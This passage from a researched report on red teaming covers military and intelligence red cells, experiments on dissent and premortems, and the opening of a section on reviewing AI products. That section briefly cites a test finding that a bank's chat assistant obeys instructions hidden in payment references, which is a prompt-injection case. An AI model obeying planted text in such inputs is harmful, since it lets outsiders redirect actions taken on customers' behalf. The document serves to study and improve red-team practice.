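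4. Stop at a decision that the plan's owner controls, in this case the decision to cut the night shift so early.
5. Change that decision or prepare for its consequences.

The fifth method is to play the opponent. The ministry calls a group that does this a red cell, and recommends a small team of experts on the opponent, if possible in a separate office so that they don't learn their own side's intentions. They work out the opponent's attitude from its circumstances, beliefs, motives and values, then predict what it will do. This guards against mirror-imaging, the assumption that others reason as we do. Before Pearl Harbor, American officials knew that Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war, and concluded that Japan would not risk an attack. But Japanese leaders expected the United States to accept its losses and negotiate.

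### The report and the reply

The team reports in writing, in a briefing, or both. The ministry wants its conclusions to be fair, constructive and impersonal, but not so tactful that they leave out hard truths. The board also wants them kept confidential, because decision-makers stop trusting a team that leaks.

The plan's owner then has to reply, and many exercises fail at this point. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, gives two examples from a year on the red team at US Central Command. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but left them out of the plans. They had no process for writing a contingency plan without an order, no incentive to complicate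 their work, and no obligation to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

Gerber proposes a duty to respond, under which planners would have to present the red team's findings to the commander and write down their reasons for setting any aside. US intelligence agencies have had a similar rule for alternative analyses since 2015. Under Gerber's rule, the bank could still reject the warning about its night shift, but a named person would have to explain why.

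### Too close or too far away

The Defense Science Board's chairman called the record of red teams in the US Department of Defense "mixed at best". The board's task force thought success depended largely on balancing independence and interaction. A team that works closely with the people it is challenging may start to share their views, or try to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. If it keeps its distance, it may misunderstand the plan, arrive too late or become what the board called "just another sideline critic".

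Some red teams in American missile defence worked too far from the system's designers. For over ten years, small groups of young officers and civilian engineers tried to invent cheap ways to defeat the system, without access to classified information about it. They completed more than a dozen projects and built many of their devices, several of which worked in flight tests. Yet the board could not tell whether the groups had much effect on the missile defence programme. Other teams exchanged detailed information with the designers and were better placed to influence the programme, but the department had found such contact hard to sustain.

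The board's conditions for success are meant to keep a team independent without isolating it. The team needs a senior protector, but it also has to deliver on time and keep confidences. It should meet often with the plan's owners, in a way that can benefit both sides. The organisation must have a way to consider the findings while it can still act on them. Timing is difficult because a late review finds problems after the money has been spent, while a harsh early one can cause a promising idea to be dropped.

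The board's most important condition is a culture that values internal criticism, which it observes is often missing in the organisations that most need red teams. If red teams do well mainly in organisations that already welcome criticism, some of their apparent success may be due to the culture. The board based its conditions on its members' experience and on programmes it examined, without a comparison that could separate the effect of red teams from the effect of culture.

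### The Navy's submarine programme

Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack only if an enemy cannot find and destroy them first. In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, proposed a separate budget for studying whether the Soviet Union could do so. The existing experts worked on hunting submarines, and Foster wrote in a memorandum that people who worked on both hunting and hiding them might come to favour one at the other's expense. *APL's Submarine Security Program*, by Holmboe and Seymour, reproduces part of the memorandum.

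The Navy gave the technical work to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. The laboratory was separate from the hunters, but its researchers knew the submarines well because the laboratory had helped develop their Polaris missiles. The researchers asked what the laws of physics would allow an enemy to do, whether or not anyone had seen the Soviet Union doing it. For each possible means of detection, they listed what they didn't know, built models and tested them at sea. If the threat proved feasible, the Navy could change its tactics or equipment. If not, the researchers stopped work on it, though they often came back to old ideas.

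*SSBN Security*, a history by Rozmus, one of the programme's founding members, reports weaknesses involving the noise the submarines made, the way crews exposed periscopes and masts, and the traces left in the water. The Navy adopted countermeasures for each. In 1985 and 1986 the programme studied how the submarines would survive a long conventional war. It found potentially serious weaknesses, because the Navy had planned only for a surprise nuclear attack followed by a single massive response. A follow-up project developed new procedures, which the Navy wrote into its operating plans.

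Rozmus admits that the programme also had not properly considered the major risk of an enemy obtaining the submarines' top-secret operational data. An enemy with that data would have less need to detect a submarine by its noise or wake. John Walker, who spied for the Soviet Union, worked for three years in the submarine operations centre in Norfolk, Virginia.

This is the best record of the four cases, because the team found specific weaknesses and the Navy fixed them. But the evidence comes from insiders. Holmboe directed the laboratory's programme, and the Defense Science Board, which praised it in 2003, had been responsible for its technical oversight. Outsiders cannot check much of the account because most of the results and some of the topics were still highly classified when McHugh, a US Navy captain, described the programme.

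### A devil's advocate for American intelligence

On October 4, 1973, two days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, a joint report by American intelligence agencies judged a major war unlikely. William Colby, director of central intelligence for about a month, concluded that analysts needed an automatic challenge to their consensus. His staff tried using a devil's advocate three times, starting with a meeting of China analysts in January 1974. That November, a review group on his staff reported on how to make the role permanent.

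The group had interviewed the managers and senior officers whose work an advocate would challenge, and most opposed the idea. They thought colleagues should question a paper during drafting. Some said role-playing would push an advocate towards ever more extreme positions, because everyone would know the disagreement was artificial. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies did not believe. The group's options ranged from an occasional challenger to a large new office. It noticed that the options managers generally found most acceptable were the ones least likely to have a real impact.

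Richard Shryock, who led the group, replied that an advocate's main job was to help analysts notice what they had overlooked, and that an outsider could do this without knowing as much as they did. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of the estimates, answered that majorities are only sometimes wrong and that the existing system could handle dissent. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal under which an advocate would normally be appointed only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong.

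No record of a decision by Colby has been found. In 1977 the CIA created a panel of senior reviewers who could act as devil's advocates on selected papers. It created the Red Cell, a small unit for unconventional analysis, two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Red Cell resembles some of the 1974 proposals, but that is weak evidence that they inspired it, because a new intelligence failure and a director who wanted the unit are enough to explain its creation.

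### Team B

In 1976, outsiders were allowed to challenge the agencies' analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had asked for a competing analysis the year before, as political opposition grew to détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union. Colby postponed the request, but the next director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it. Three "B teams" examined the same evidence as the agencies' own analysts, the "A teams". One pair of teams studied Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the third Soviet strategic objectives.

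The first two B teams worked constructively and attracted no publicity. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, turned from the military question to Soviet aims in general and wrote a long attack on the A team's analysts. Someone soon leaked the report, which angered Bush, and opponents of détente used it to argue their case.

People still disagree about what went wrong. Pipes defended the team's work, while Anne Cahn's history, *Killing Détente*, treats the episode as an attack on the CIA by the political right. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who helped develop structured methods of analysis, considered structured debate useful but remembered this experiment as "predictable failure and entrenched warfare" and a bad model. In 2005, a presidential commission called for more contrarian analysis but criticised Team B for challenging the agencies only from the more hawkish side.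 *Red Team or Red Herring?* (2021) compares Team B with a Pentagon group that reviewed intelligence on terrorism before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and concludes that the later case casts further doubt on red teams in policy settings.

Two of the three exercises set two teams against each other and went smoothly, so competition does not by itself explain the trouble in the third. Missile accuracy is a narrower and more technical question than what Soviet leaders ultimately wanted. The choice of team members could influence the answer much more on the broader question.

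### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge was a large war game in which US Joint Forces Command tried out new ways of fighting. The command called it an experiment and promised the opposing force some freedom to act. In the best-known episode, that force, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, launched a surprise attack with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and limited what the opposing force could do. Van Riper gave up command partway through and later said the organisers had scripted the result.

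Senior officers rejected that charge. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that leaving the dead out of play would have wasted the remaining days of the experiment. The Defense Science Board sided largely with Van Riper, calling the game "more demonstration than experiment". Restoring the ships let the troops continue, but the later limits made the American side's victory poor evidence that its new methods worked.

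The board describes an older example of the same problem. In May 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its plan for the battle of Midway, and Rear Admiral Ugaki, who was presiding, overruled the umpires when their decisions hurt the Japanese side. Someone asked how the Japanese carriers would respond if American carriers appeared on their flank. The answer was vague, and nobody prepared a better one before American carriers did appear there in the battle a month later. The board took the story from a book co-written by Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese officer whose account of the battle historians have since disputed.

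Joint Forces Command told the board that red teams should start work before an organisation has committed large sums of money, and therefore people's careers, to an idea. It reasoned that an experiment can succeed even if the idea it tests fails, as long as somebody learns from it.

### Counting failures that did not happen

Four well-known cases are weak evidence of how red teaming usually goes. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study, covers more routine work. Structured analytic techniques are what the intelligence agencies call step-by-step methods such as assumptions checks and devil's advocacy. The agencies had been promoting these methods heavily since the mistaken judgements about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Artner, Girven and Bruce, who wrote the study, found that none of the agencies they asked routinely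 measured how often analysts used the methods or whether they improved the analysis.

Artner and colleagues then reviewed 63 intelligence papers as a pilot study. Signs of at least one technique appeared in 18 of them.

| Papers reviewed | Number | Showing some use of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

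The papers that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes. One CIA paper, for example, examined four assumptions behind a widely held judgement and what would follow if each was wrong. Many of the others were also good, but they tended to assume current trends would continue.

This result is weaker than it sounds because more than half of the 18 papers set out alternative scenarios, so they considered several outcomes almost by definition. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that were already open-ended. Artner and colleagues present the review as a trial of a method for evaluating the techniques. It is reasonable evidence that such techniques broaden a paper, but it provides no evidence that they improve accuracy, because the researchers did not check whether the papers' judgements proved correct.

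Accuracy would be hard to measure even with more papers. A technique may leave no trace in the finished text, and the analyst might have reached the same conclusion without it. A simple score for correct judgements would also reward analysts for answering easy questions.

A red team's record is also hard to judge because a useful warning can remove the evidence that it was correct. Suppose the bank's team predicts a disaster at midnight, the bank keeps its night shift, and no disaster happens. The team may have prevented one, or the bank may have paid for staff it didn't need. If the bank ignores the warning and the disaster happens, the team was clearly right but didn't prevent it. The warnings people remember are therefore probably ones that were ignored. Gerber's two examples are of this kind, and they don't show how many of the same team's other challenges were mistaken.

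The US Air Force's red team measured its success more simply, by whether its data had changed a development plan or a purchase. That shows influence, but a persuasive team can be influential and wrong. A better test would compare similar plans with and without a red team, but few organisations make enough comparable plans. If 30% of plans failed without a red team and 20% with one, a researcher would need about 290 plans of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

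The submarine programme could partly avoid this problem because its researchers could test at sea whether a particular sensor would detect a submarine, without waiting for an enemy to try. The bank can rehearse a night without staff but not how its customers would behave over six months.

### From separate teams to a habit of mind

Nobody had good figures for what separate teams achieved, but their drawbacks were obvious. The previous edition of the British handbook, from 2013, was about using independent red teams to help decision-makers. By 2021 the ministry had concluded that such teams took a long time to form, organisations often lacked the resources for them, and events could move too fast for them. Planners might also resent an outside team, or an unscrupulous manager might use one to attack a rival's work.

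The new edition therefore asks everyone to adopt a "red team mindset" and use quick techniques in everyday work. In a meeting, for example, everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior people speak last. The ministry still recommends separate teams for complex problems when there is time. The quick methods need fewer resources and let criticism start earlier, but they give up some of the independence that Foster wanted for the submarine programme. The ministry says that playing devil's advocate against one's own plan takes "some tricky mental gymnastics".

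The US Army also moved away from specialist teams, but with less of a plan for replacing them. In 2021 it closed its red-team school at Fort Leavenworth. Oren (2026) reports in *Maximize Your Returns* that the Army moved the school's $2.5 million to other priorities. Gerber says that no successor was named, which left the teaching scattered across other military schools and online courses. Many commands gave up the standing teams that questioned their own side's reasoning but kept groups that imitate the enemy, the part of red teaming that most resembles an attack on a chatbot.

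The Army's red-team positions lasted a little longer than the school. Oren found 235 of them in the Army's personnel system in September 2024, but too few trained people to make the work credible. A year later, the Army formally removed the positions from its divisions, as Garri Hendell reports in The Forge, an Australian military website. Hendell thinks support faded when the Army turned from fighting insurgents back to preparing for large conventional wars. Gerber puts more weight on shortages of time and money and on a dislike of being challenged.

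Oren wants the Army to restore the training and extend it to smaller units, but some of the evidence for doing so is weak. Two of the successes Oren credits to red teaming, the deception before the Normandy landings in 1944 and the invasion of Panama in 1989, happened before the school opened in 2004. They illustrate the value of understanding an enemy, but they aren't evidence that the school's training works.

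## Do experiments show that organised dissent improves decisions?

Few organisations can compare similar plans with and without a red team, but researchers can approximate this in a laboratory by giving many small groups the same problem and organising dissent in only some of them. Groups that argue mostly do better in these experiments than groups that agree easily, though the results also suggest that a critic who objects on instructions helps less than one who really disagrees. Premortems usually make people less confident in a plan, but fewer experiments have tested whether they improve it.

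### Argument compared with consensus

This research began with Mason's 1969 study of dialectical inquiry, in which challengers present a complete rival plan to the proposal. Fjermestad counted 52 studies of dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy over the following fifty years (*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, 2019). In a typical experiment, small groups read a business case and recommend what the company should do. Some groups use one of the two methods, while comparison groups seek consensus or start from unchallenged expert advice. The researchers then compare the quality of the recommendations.

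Fjermestad cites a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan as part of the evidence that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy can both improve decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, then tested fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Groups using either method made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more. Neither method beat the other. Decisions improved and took less time as the managers gained experience with the three approaches, so a company that tries devil's advocacy only once may not see its full benefit.

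Members of the groups that argued were less willing to accept their group's decision. That could matter at the bank, where the people who argue over the release plan may also have to carry it out.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did. This suggests that argument improves decisions by making better use of what individuals can contribute. The result is modest, however, because a group could beat its average member by listening to its most capable one.

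Researchers have argued for decades about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that devil's advocacy groups considered more options and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice. But in the two business-game experiments described in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), dialectical inquiry put the simulated companies in the best long-term position. The players, business students in one experiment and experienced managers in the other, were also more satisfied with it, contrary to earlier findings.

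Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, statistically combined the results of earlier studies to try to settle the dispute, but reached different conclusions from a previous review of the same studies. Later researchers cite another meta-analysis by Schwenk, published in 1990, as evidence that both methods improve group decisions. Thirty years later, Fjermestad still found a split between experiments, mostly with students, which favoured devil's advocacy, and case and field studies with practising managers, which supported dialectical inquiry. The field results are weaker evidence on this point, because a company that tries one method on one decision has nothing to compare it with.

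Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that both methods add structure to a discussion as well as dissent, so the structure could be what helps. A fairer comparison would give the consensus groups an equally structured procedure without a critic.

### Does the critic have to mean it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigning people to disagree could produce the benefits of disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of two experiments that compared devil's advocacy with authentic dissent, in which the dissenter holds the opposing view.

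In the first experiment, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The researchers had written the messages in advance. Each participant favoured a low sum, under $150,000, and learned that two of the others agreed. The fourth member either agreed or argued for a high sum. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were an honest opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

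Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting the position they already held, so the exercise had apparently helped them convince themselves that they were right.

One plausible reason for this is that a colleague who sincerely wants to pay far more gives others cause to think they have missed something, while a colleague following instructions does not. Nemeth adds that people treat the exchange differently when the other person is playing a part, because nobody can change that person's mind. They may prepare rebuttals instead of asking what the other person has seen, and each objection they answer makes them more confident in their original view.

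*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would work better. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer over eight rounds, with one member secretly typing from a script. Some groups did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, and some knew that the advocate believed the argument. The participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

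Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three versions of devil's advocacy, whose results did not differ from one another. In one version, the advocate held the same opinion as the authentic dissenter and typed the same words, and the only difference was that the experimenter had asked for them.

This result is awkward for red teams. Suppose the bank's head of fraud sincerely believes the release plan is dangerous. If the chief operating officer appoints that person as devil's advocate, colleagues may start to treat the warnings as part of the role.

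But the experiments measured only what individuals wrote after reading scripted messages, which is much narrower than a red team's work. They didn't show that any group made a better decision. As Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note, facing a dissenting opinion alone may have different effects from discussing it in a group. A real critic can also bring new facts, such as a record of wrong payments made overnight, which is equally useful to the bank whether or not the person who found it was told to look.

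Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared genuine dissent with devil's advocacy. They recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations and asked each to choose between alternatives. They formed groups of three in which either everyone had made the same choice or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. They measured whether each group looked mainly for information that supported the alternative it favoured.

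Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this one-sided search. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who are less sure of their choice have more reason to look at evidence against it. The experiment is more relevant to professional work than Nemeth's, although a balanced search for information does not guarantee a good decision.

Assigning a devil's advocate may help most where people already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Three-person groups divided money between two options over several decisions. The tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gives people who already have doubts an excuse to express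 them.

### Why real disagreement is hard to arrange

A manager can easily appoint a devil's advocate but cannot order anyone to disagree sincerely. To get sincere disagreement, the experimenters asked people for their opinions in private and then put those who disagreed in the same group. The bank could do the same by asking a dozen employees to write down their opinions of the release plan and choosing reviewers whose answers differ. This works only if some of the employees disagree and are willing to say so. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite research showing that members of decision-making groups in organisations often keep dissenting views to themselves.

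Even a dissenter who speaks up may change nobody's vote. Cohen and Berryessa (2026), in *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, ran seven mock juries by video call, with 35 students as jurors and a trained confederate in each jury. If the other five jurors agreed, which happened in six juries, the confederate voted against them and argued from the facts of the case. Cohen and Berryessa expected the arguments for reasonable doubt to move jurors towards acquittal. Instead, all six people who had privately favoured "not guilty" before the discussion favoured "guilty" after it.

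Every jury in the pilot study included a confederate, so the study cannot show what difference the dissent made. The six may also have changed their minds for good reasons, such as a persuasive reading of the evidence. But the recordings show jurors responding to dissent by discussing ambiguous evidence and competing interpretations, so the dissent may have affected their reasoning without changing the verdict.

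### When each person knows part of the answer

A group can also decide badly because its members know different things, even when nobody is biased or afraid to speak. Suppose three managers at the bank are choosing between two suppliers for the chat assistant. All of them know that supplier A is cheaper and quicker to install. The lawyer also knows that A stores customer data abroad, the engineer knows that its service failed twice last year, and the head of complaints knows that another bank's customers disliked it. Each manager sees two advantages and one drawback, so all three prefer A. Together they know of three serious drawbacks, and sharing them might well change the decision.

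In a hidden profile, group members can identify the best choice only by combining what they know. This is useful for testing group decisions because the researchers know the right answer. In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 study, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the researchers had divided it among them. Lu and colleagues later combined 65 studies and found, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when they faced a hidden profile.

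Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used the task to test whether disagreement helps. Students in groups of three chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student received only six of the ten facts about each candidate, selected so that the best one appeared to have three strengths and three weaknesses, and the others four strengths and two weaknesses. The students memorised their facts and privately chose a candidate. The experimenters used those choices to form the groups, then told each group that its members knew different things and that one candidate was clearly the best.

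| Opinions before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| All had the full information | 19 | 100% |

The groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that began in agreement. They also mentioned more of the available facts, 71% against 54%. One group that began in agreement exchanged preferences and chose its candidate without mentioning any of the facts. Groups in which all three members disagreed mentioned more of the facts than groups split two against one, 74% against 67%, but they were no more likely to choose the best candidate.

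The evidence that disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong is fragile. Groups that disagreed chose correctly 26% of the time, compared with 7% of the 28 groups that began in agreement, but the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more of those 28 had chosen correctly. Choosing at random among the four candidates would succeed 25% of the time, about as often as the groups that disagreed. The recordings suggest that disagreement worked by getting groups to talk more about the best candidate, which guessing would not explain. But Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in 1985, when groups designed to disagree succeeded 12% of the time and those designed to agree 24%. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the 1985 study found no benefit because at most 15 of its 57 groups actually held the intended mix of opinions.

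The gain from including someone who already favoured the best candidate is much clearer. That person's opinion may not explain all of the gain, since students who saw merit in the best candidate from incomplete information may also have been better at the task. Either way, an organisation that chooses reviewers with different views improves its chance of including someone who is right, without needing to know who that is.

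### Assigned critics and hidden information

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden-profile task than groups that discussed it freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which Waddell and colleagues thought could make a decision harder to carry out. The evidence for the improvement is limited. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, call the effect small and note that it appeared in a subset of only 25 groups. They also cite a 2015 review by Sohrab and colleagues, which found no robust effect of devil's advocacy or several other discussion procedures on hidden-profile tasks.

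Coffeng and colleagues ran a test with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who were professionally trained and received substantial salaries. Working in groups of three, they chose among three candidates for a management job. In 15 groups, each member argued for an assigned candidate. Eight groups listed the pros and cons of every candidate, and 24 held an ordinary discussion.

Only a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate, fewer than if they had picked at random. Most chose the candidate the majority had preferred at the start. The two procedures did not significantly improve the decisions, but they made participants feel that they had weighed the pros and cons properly. The British Ministry of Defence warns about this kind of false reassurance.

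The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With about two dozen groups on each side of the comparison, the researchers had a good chance of detecting an effect only if a procedure raised the success rate from 20% to around 60%. They also assigned procedures to whole meetings instead of individual groups, so differences between the meetings could have affected the result.

Advocacy might not help much with a hidden profile, because a person assigned to defend a candidate still knows only some of the facts, and others may not realise that the facts they hold are important. A red team that interviews people separately and reads their documents may do better than one that stages a debate. At the bank, the team could ask the lawyer, the engineer and the head of complaints what each knows before anyone expresses a preference.

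A group also has to combine the information. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021), in *Group-level integrative complexity*, asked groups of four students to write a joint statement on a complicated social and political question, with 12 groups in each condition. They scored the statements from 1 to 7 for how many perspectives the group recognised and how well it connected them. Real disagreement led groups to include more perspectives. The highest-scoring groups also used a procedure in which two members began the discussion and the others joined one at a time, with a summary before each arrival. The question had no right answer, so the scores measure the breadth and coherence of the groups' reasoning, not its accuracy.

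### Premortems and the missing 30%

The best-known figure in premortem research is a misquotation. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends that teams imagine their project has already failed and explain why. It cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment counted reasons without judging their quality. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than those who imagined that it might happen.

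Many later studies measured confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

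Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who reviewed a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed completely. Others imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. The premortem reduced confidence more than the other conditions did, with a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group, but it was too small to show that the two are equivalent.

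Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a plan has an 80% chance of success and a premortem lowers the team's estimate from 80% to 60%, the estimate has become less accurate. Researchers who measure only confidence cannot distinguish this from a useful correction. The rise in confidence after the students proposed solutions is just as hard to interpret, since it would be justified only if the solutions were good.

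Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, looked for side effects of premortems in a pilot and three larger studies, for which they registered their plans in advance. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball play-off results, made fantasy football predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified outcome, or did no such exercise.

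The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. People who did the premortem were no more likely than the others to act on what they had written, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

The participants worked alone on their own predictions and goals, so the result may not apply to a team reviewing a shared plan. Unlike these exercises, the ministry's version of the premortem guards against excuses by requiring the team to trace each cause back to a decision that the plan's owner controls.

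Listing possible problems may not reliably correct overconfidence. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students who listed reasons they might do badly in an exam no longer overestimated how well they would do or underestimated how long their preparation would take. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and did not find these effects. A premortem relies on much the same idea, except that people assume the failure has already happened.

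### Do premortems produce better plans?

Two studies assessed the teams' work, not just their confidence. In an experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016), which Collins describes in detail, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to review a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo, find its risks and suggest changes. Some teams had learned to do a premortem, and the others used ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

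The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and they proposed more effective changes to the plan. The exercise was based on a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, and the premortem teams were also better at finding those. This is stronger evidence than a change in confidence, because the researchers could compare the warnings with what had gone wrong. But 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams, and they all worked on the same plan.

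*Premortem light* (2016) describes a field test with 48 cadets from the officer-training programme at Michigan Technological University. Small teams completed six unfamiliar physical challenges, using a short premortem to check their plans for half and their usual method for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors. They took no longer overall to complete the challenges.

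The teams in this experiment had to carry out their plans, which few other experiments required. Each team was also compared with itself, so differences in ability between teams matter less. But the cadets knew when they were using the new technique, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention people give to anything new. The teams could also finish their tasks within a single course and see errors almost immediately, whereas the bank's mistakes might take months to appear.

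### From the laboratory to a real review

Many of the participants in these experiments were students, but professionals have often behaved similarly. Schweiger and colleagues' middle managers made better decisions when they argued. Employees and managers searched for information more fairly when their disagreement was genuine. Dutch board members did badly on the same kind of hidden-profile task that most student groups fail. Experience and seniority do not seem to protect people from the problems that organised dissent is meant to address.

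The tasks are harder to generalise from. Most last about an hour, and the researchers supply all the facts. No participant has spent two years on the plan or needs it to succeed to win a promotion. A red team at the bank would have weeks to interview staff and examine records, so it could find problems that discussion alone would not reveal. The bank's managers would also have much more to lose than a student does, and they might resist criticism more strongly. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate the value of a professional review.

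The experiments also leave out the person who decides whether to listen to the critic. In most of them, the critic belongs to the group that decides, and the experiment ends when the group has chosen. A red team usually reports to someone else, who can ignore its advice. Fjermestad notes that leadership plays a clear part in the case and field studies but is missing from the experiments.

Researchers could build on the torpedo exercise to get closer to real conditions. They could disguise plans that later failed and give each one to several professional red teams, along with the documents its planners had at the time. Other reviewers would have the same documents and the same number of days but work without a red-team method. Researchers could then judge the quality of each group's criticism by counting the real causes of failure it found and the false alarms it raised, without waiting years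 for a new plan to fail.

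## What do teams of people add when the system under review is an AI?

None of those experiments asked a team to review an AI product. Reviewers of such a product can examine both the model and everything the organisation builds around it, but several critics argue that companies put nearly all their effort into the model. Varied groups have found failures that a team of engineers could easily miss, such as insults that outsiders don't recognise and safeguards that work less well in languages other than English. There is much less evidence on whether finding these failures improved any product.

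### Reviewing more than the model

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine the whole system as well as the model. They call this wider review macro-level red teaming, and it covers seven stages of the system's life, from the first idea to retirement. The table gives some of their questions, with examples of what each might mean for the bank's chat assistant.

| Stage | What the red team asks | At the bank |
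|---|---|---|
| Inception | Does this problem need AI, and what must the system never do? | Would a better search page answer most questions? |
| Design | How might people rely on the system too much, or game it? | Can customers tell when the assistant is unsure? |
| Data | Whom does the data leave out, and could someone tamper with it? | Do the sample conversations include customers in debt? |
| Development | Could outside software or a fault in training introduce a weakness? | Who checks the code that connects the assistant to payments? |
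| Deployment | If part of the system fails, does the rest keep working? | Can staff suspend payments but leave the rest running? |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice a gradual decline? | Who reads the alerts at midnight? |
| Retirement | What happens to the data, and to people who depend on the system? | Which other services still use the assistant's records? |

Majumdar and colleagues also want the wider review and the tests of the model to guide each other. If testers find that the assistant obeys instructions in payment references, reviewers should ask who else can write text it reads. If reviewers learn that the bank is cutting its night shift, testers should check what the assistant does when there is nobody to take over from it.

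In 2024, Air Canada was held liable for a wrong answer that its customer-service chatbot gave about a ticket. Testing the model might have caught the error. But a team needs a lawyer to judge whether an airline must honour what its chatbot tells people, and few model-testing teams include one.

The proposal is untested. Majumdar and colleagues argue from experience in cybersecurity and from systems theory, and report no project that followed the seven stages. They also admit that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI systems, which behave probabilistically, and that coordinating so many people would be hard.

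*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public red-teaming events. Singh and colleagues describe most exercises as having four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and use the results to improve and test models. The third step consists almost entirely of typing prompts. Singh and colleagues think red teams should also examine how an organisation builds a model and where people will use it. They cite research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that looked for causes in routine practices as well as in faulty parts.

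### Who decides what counts as harm?

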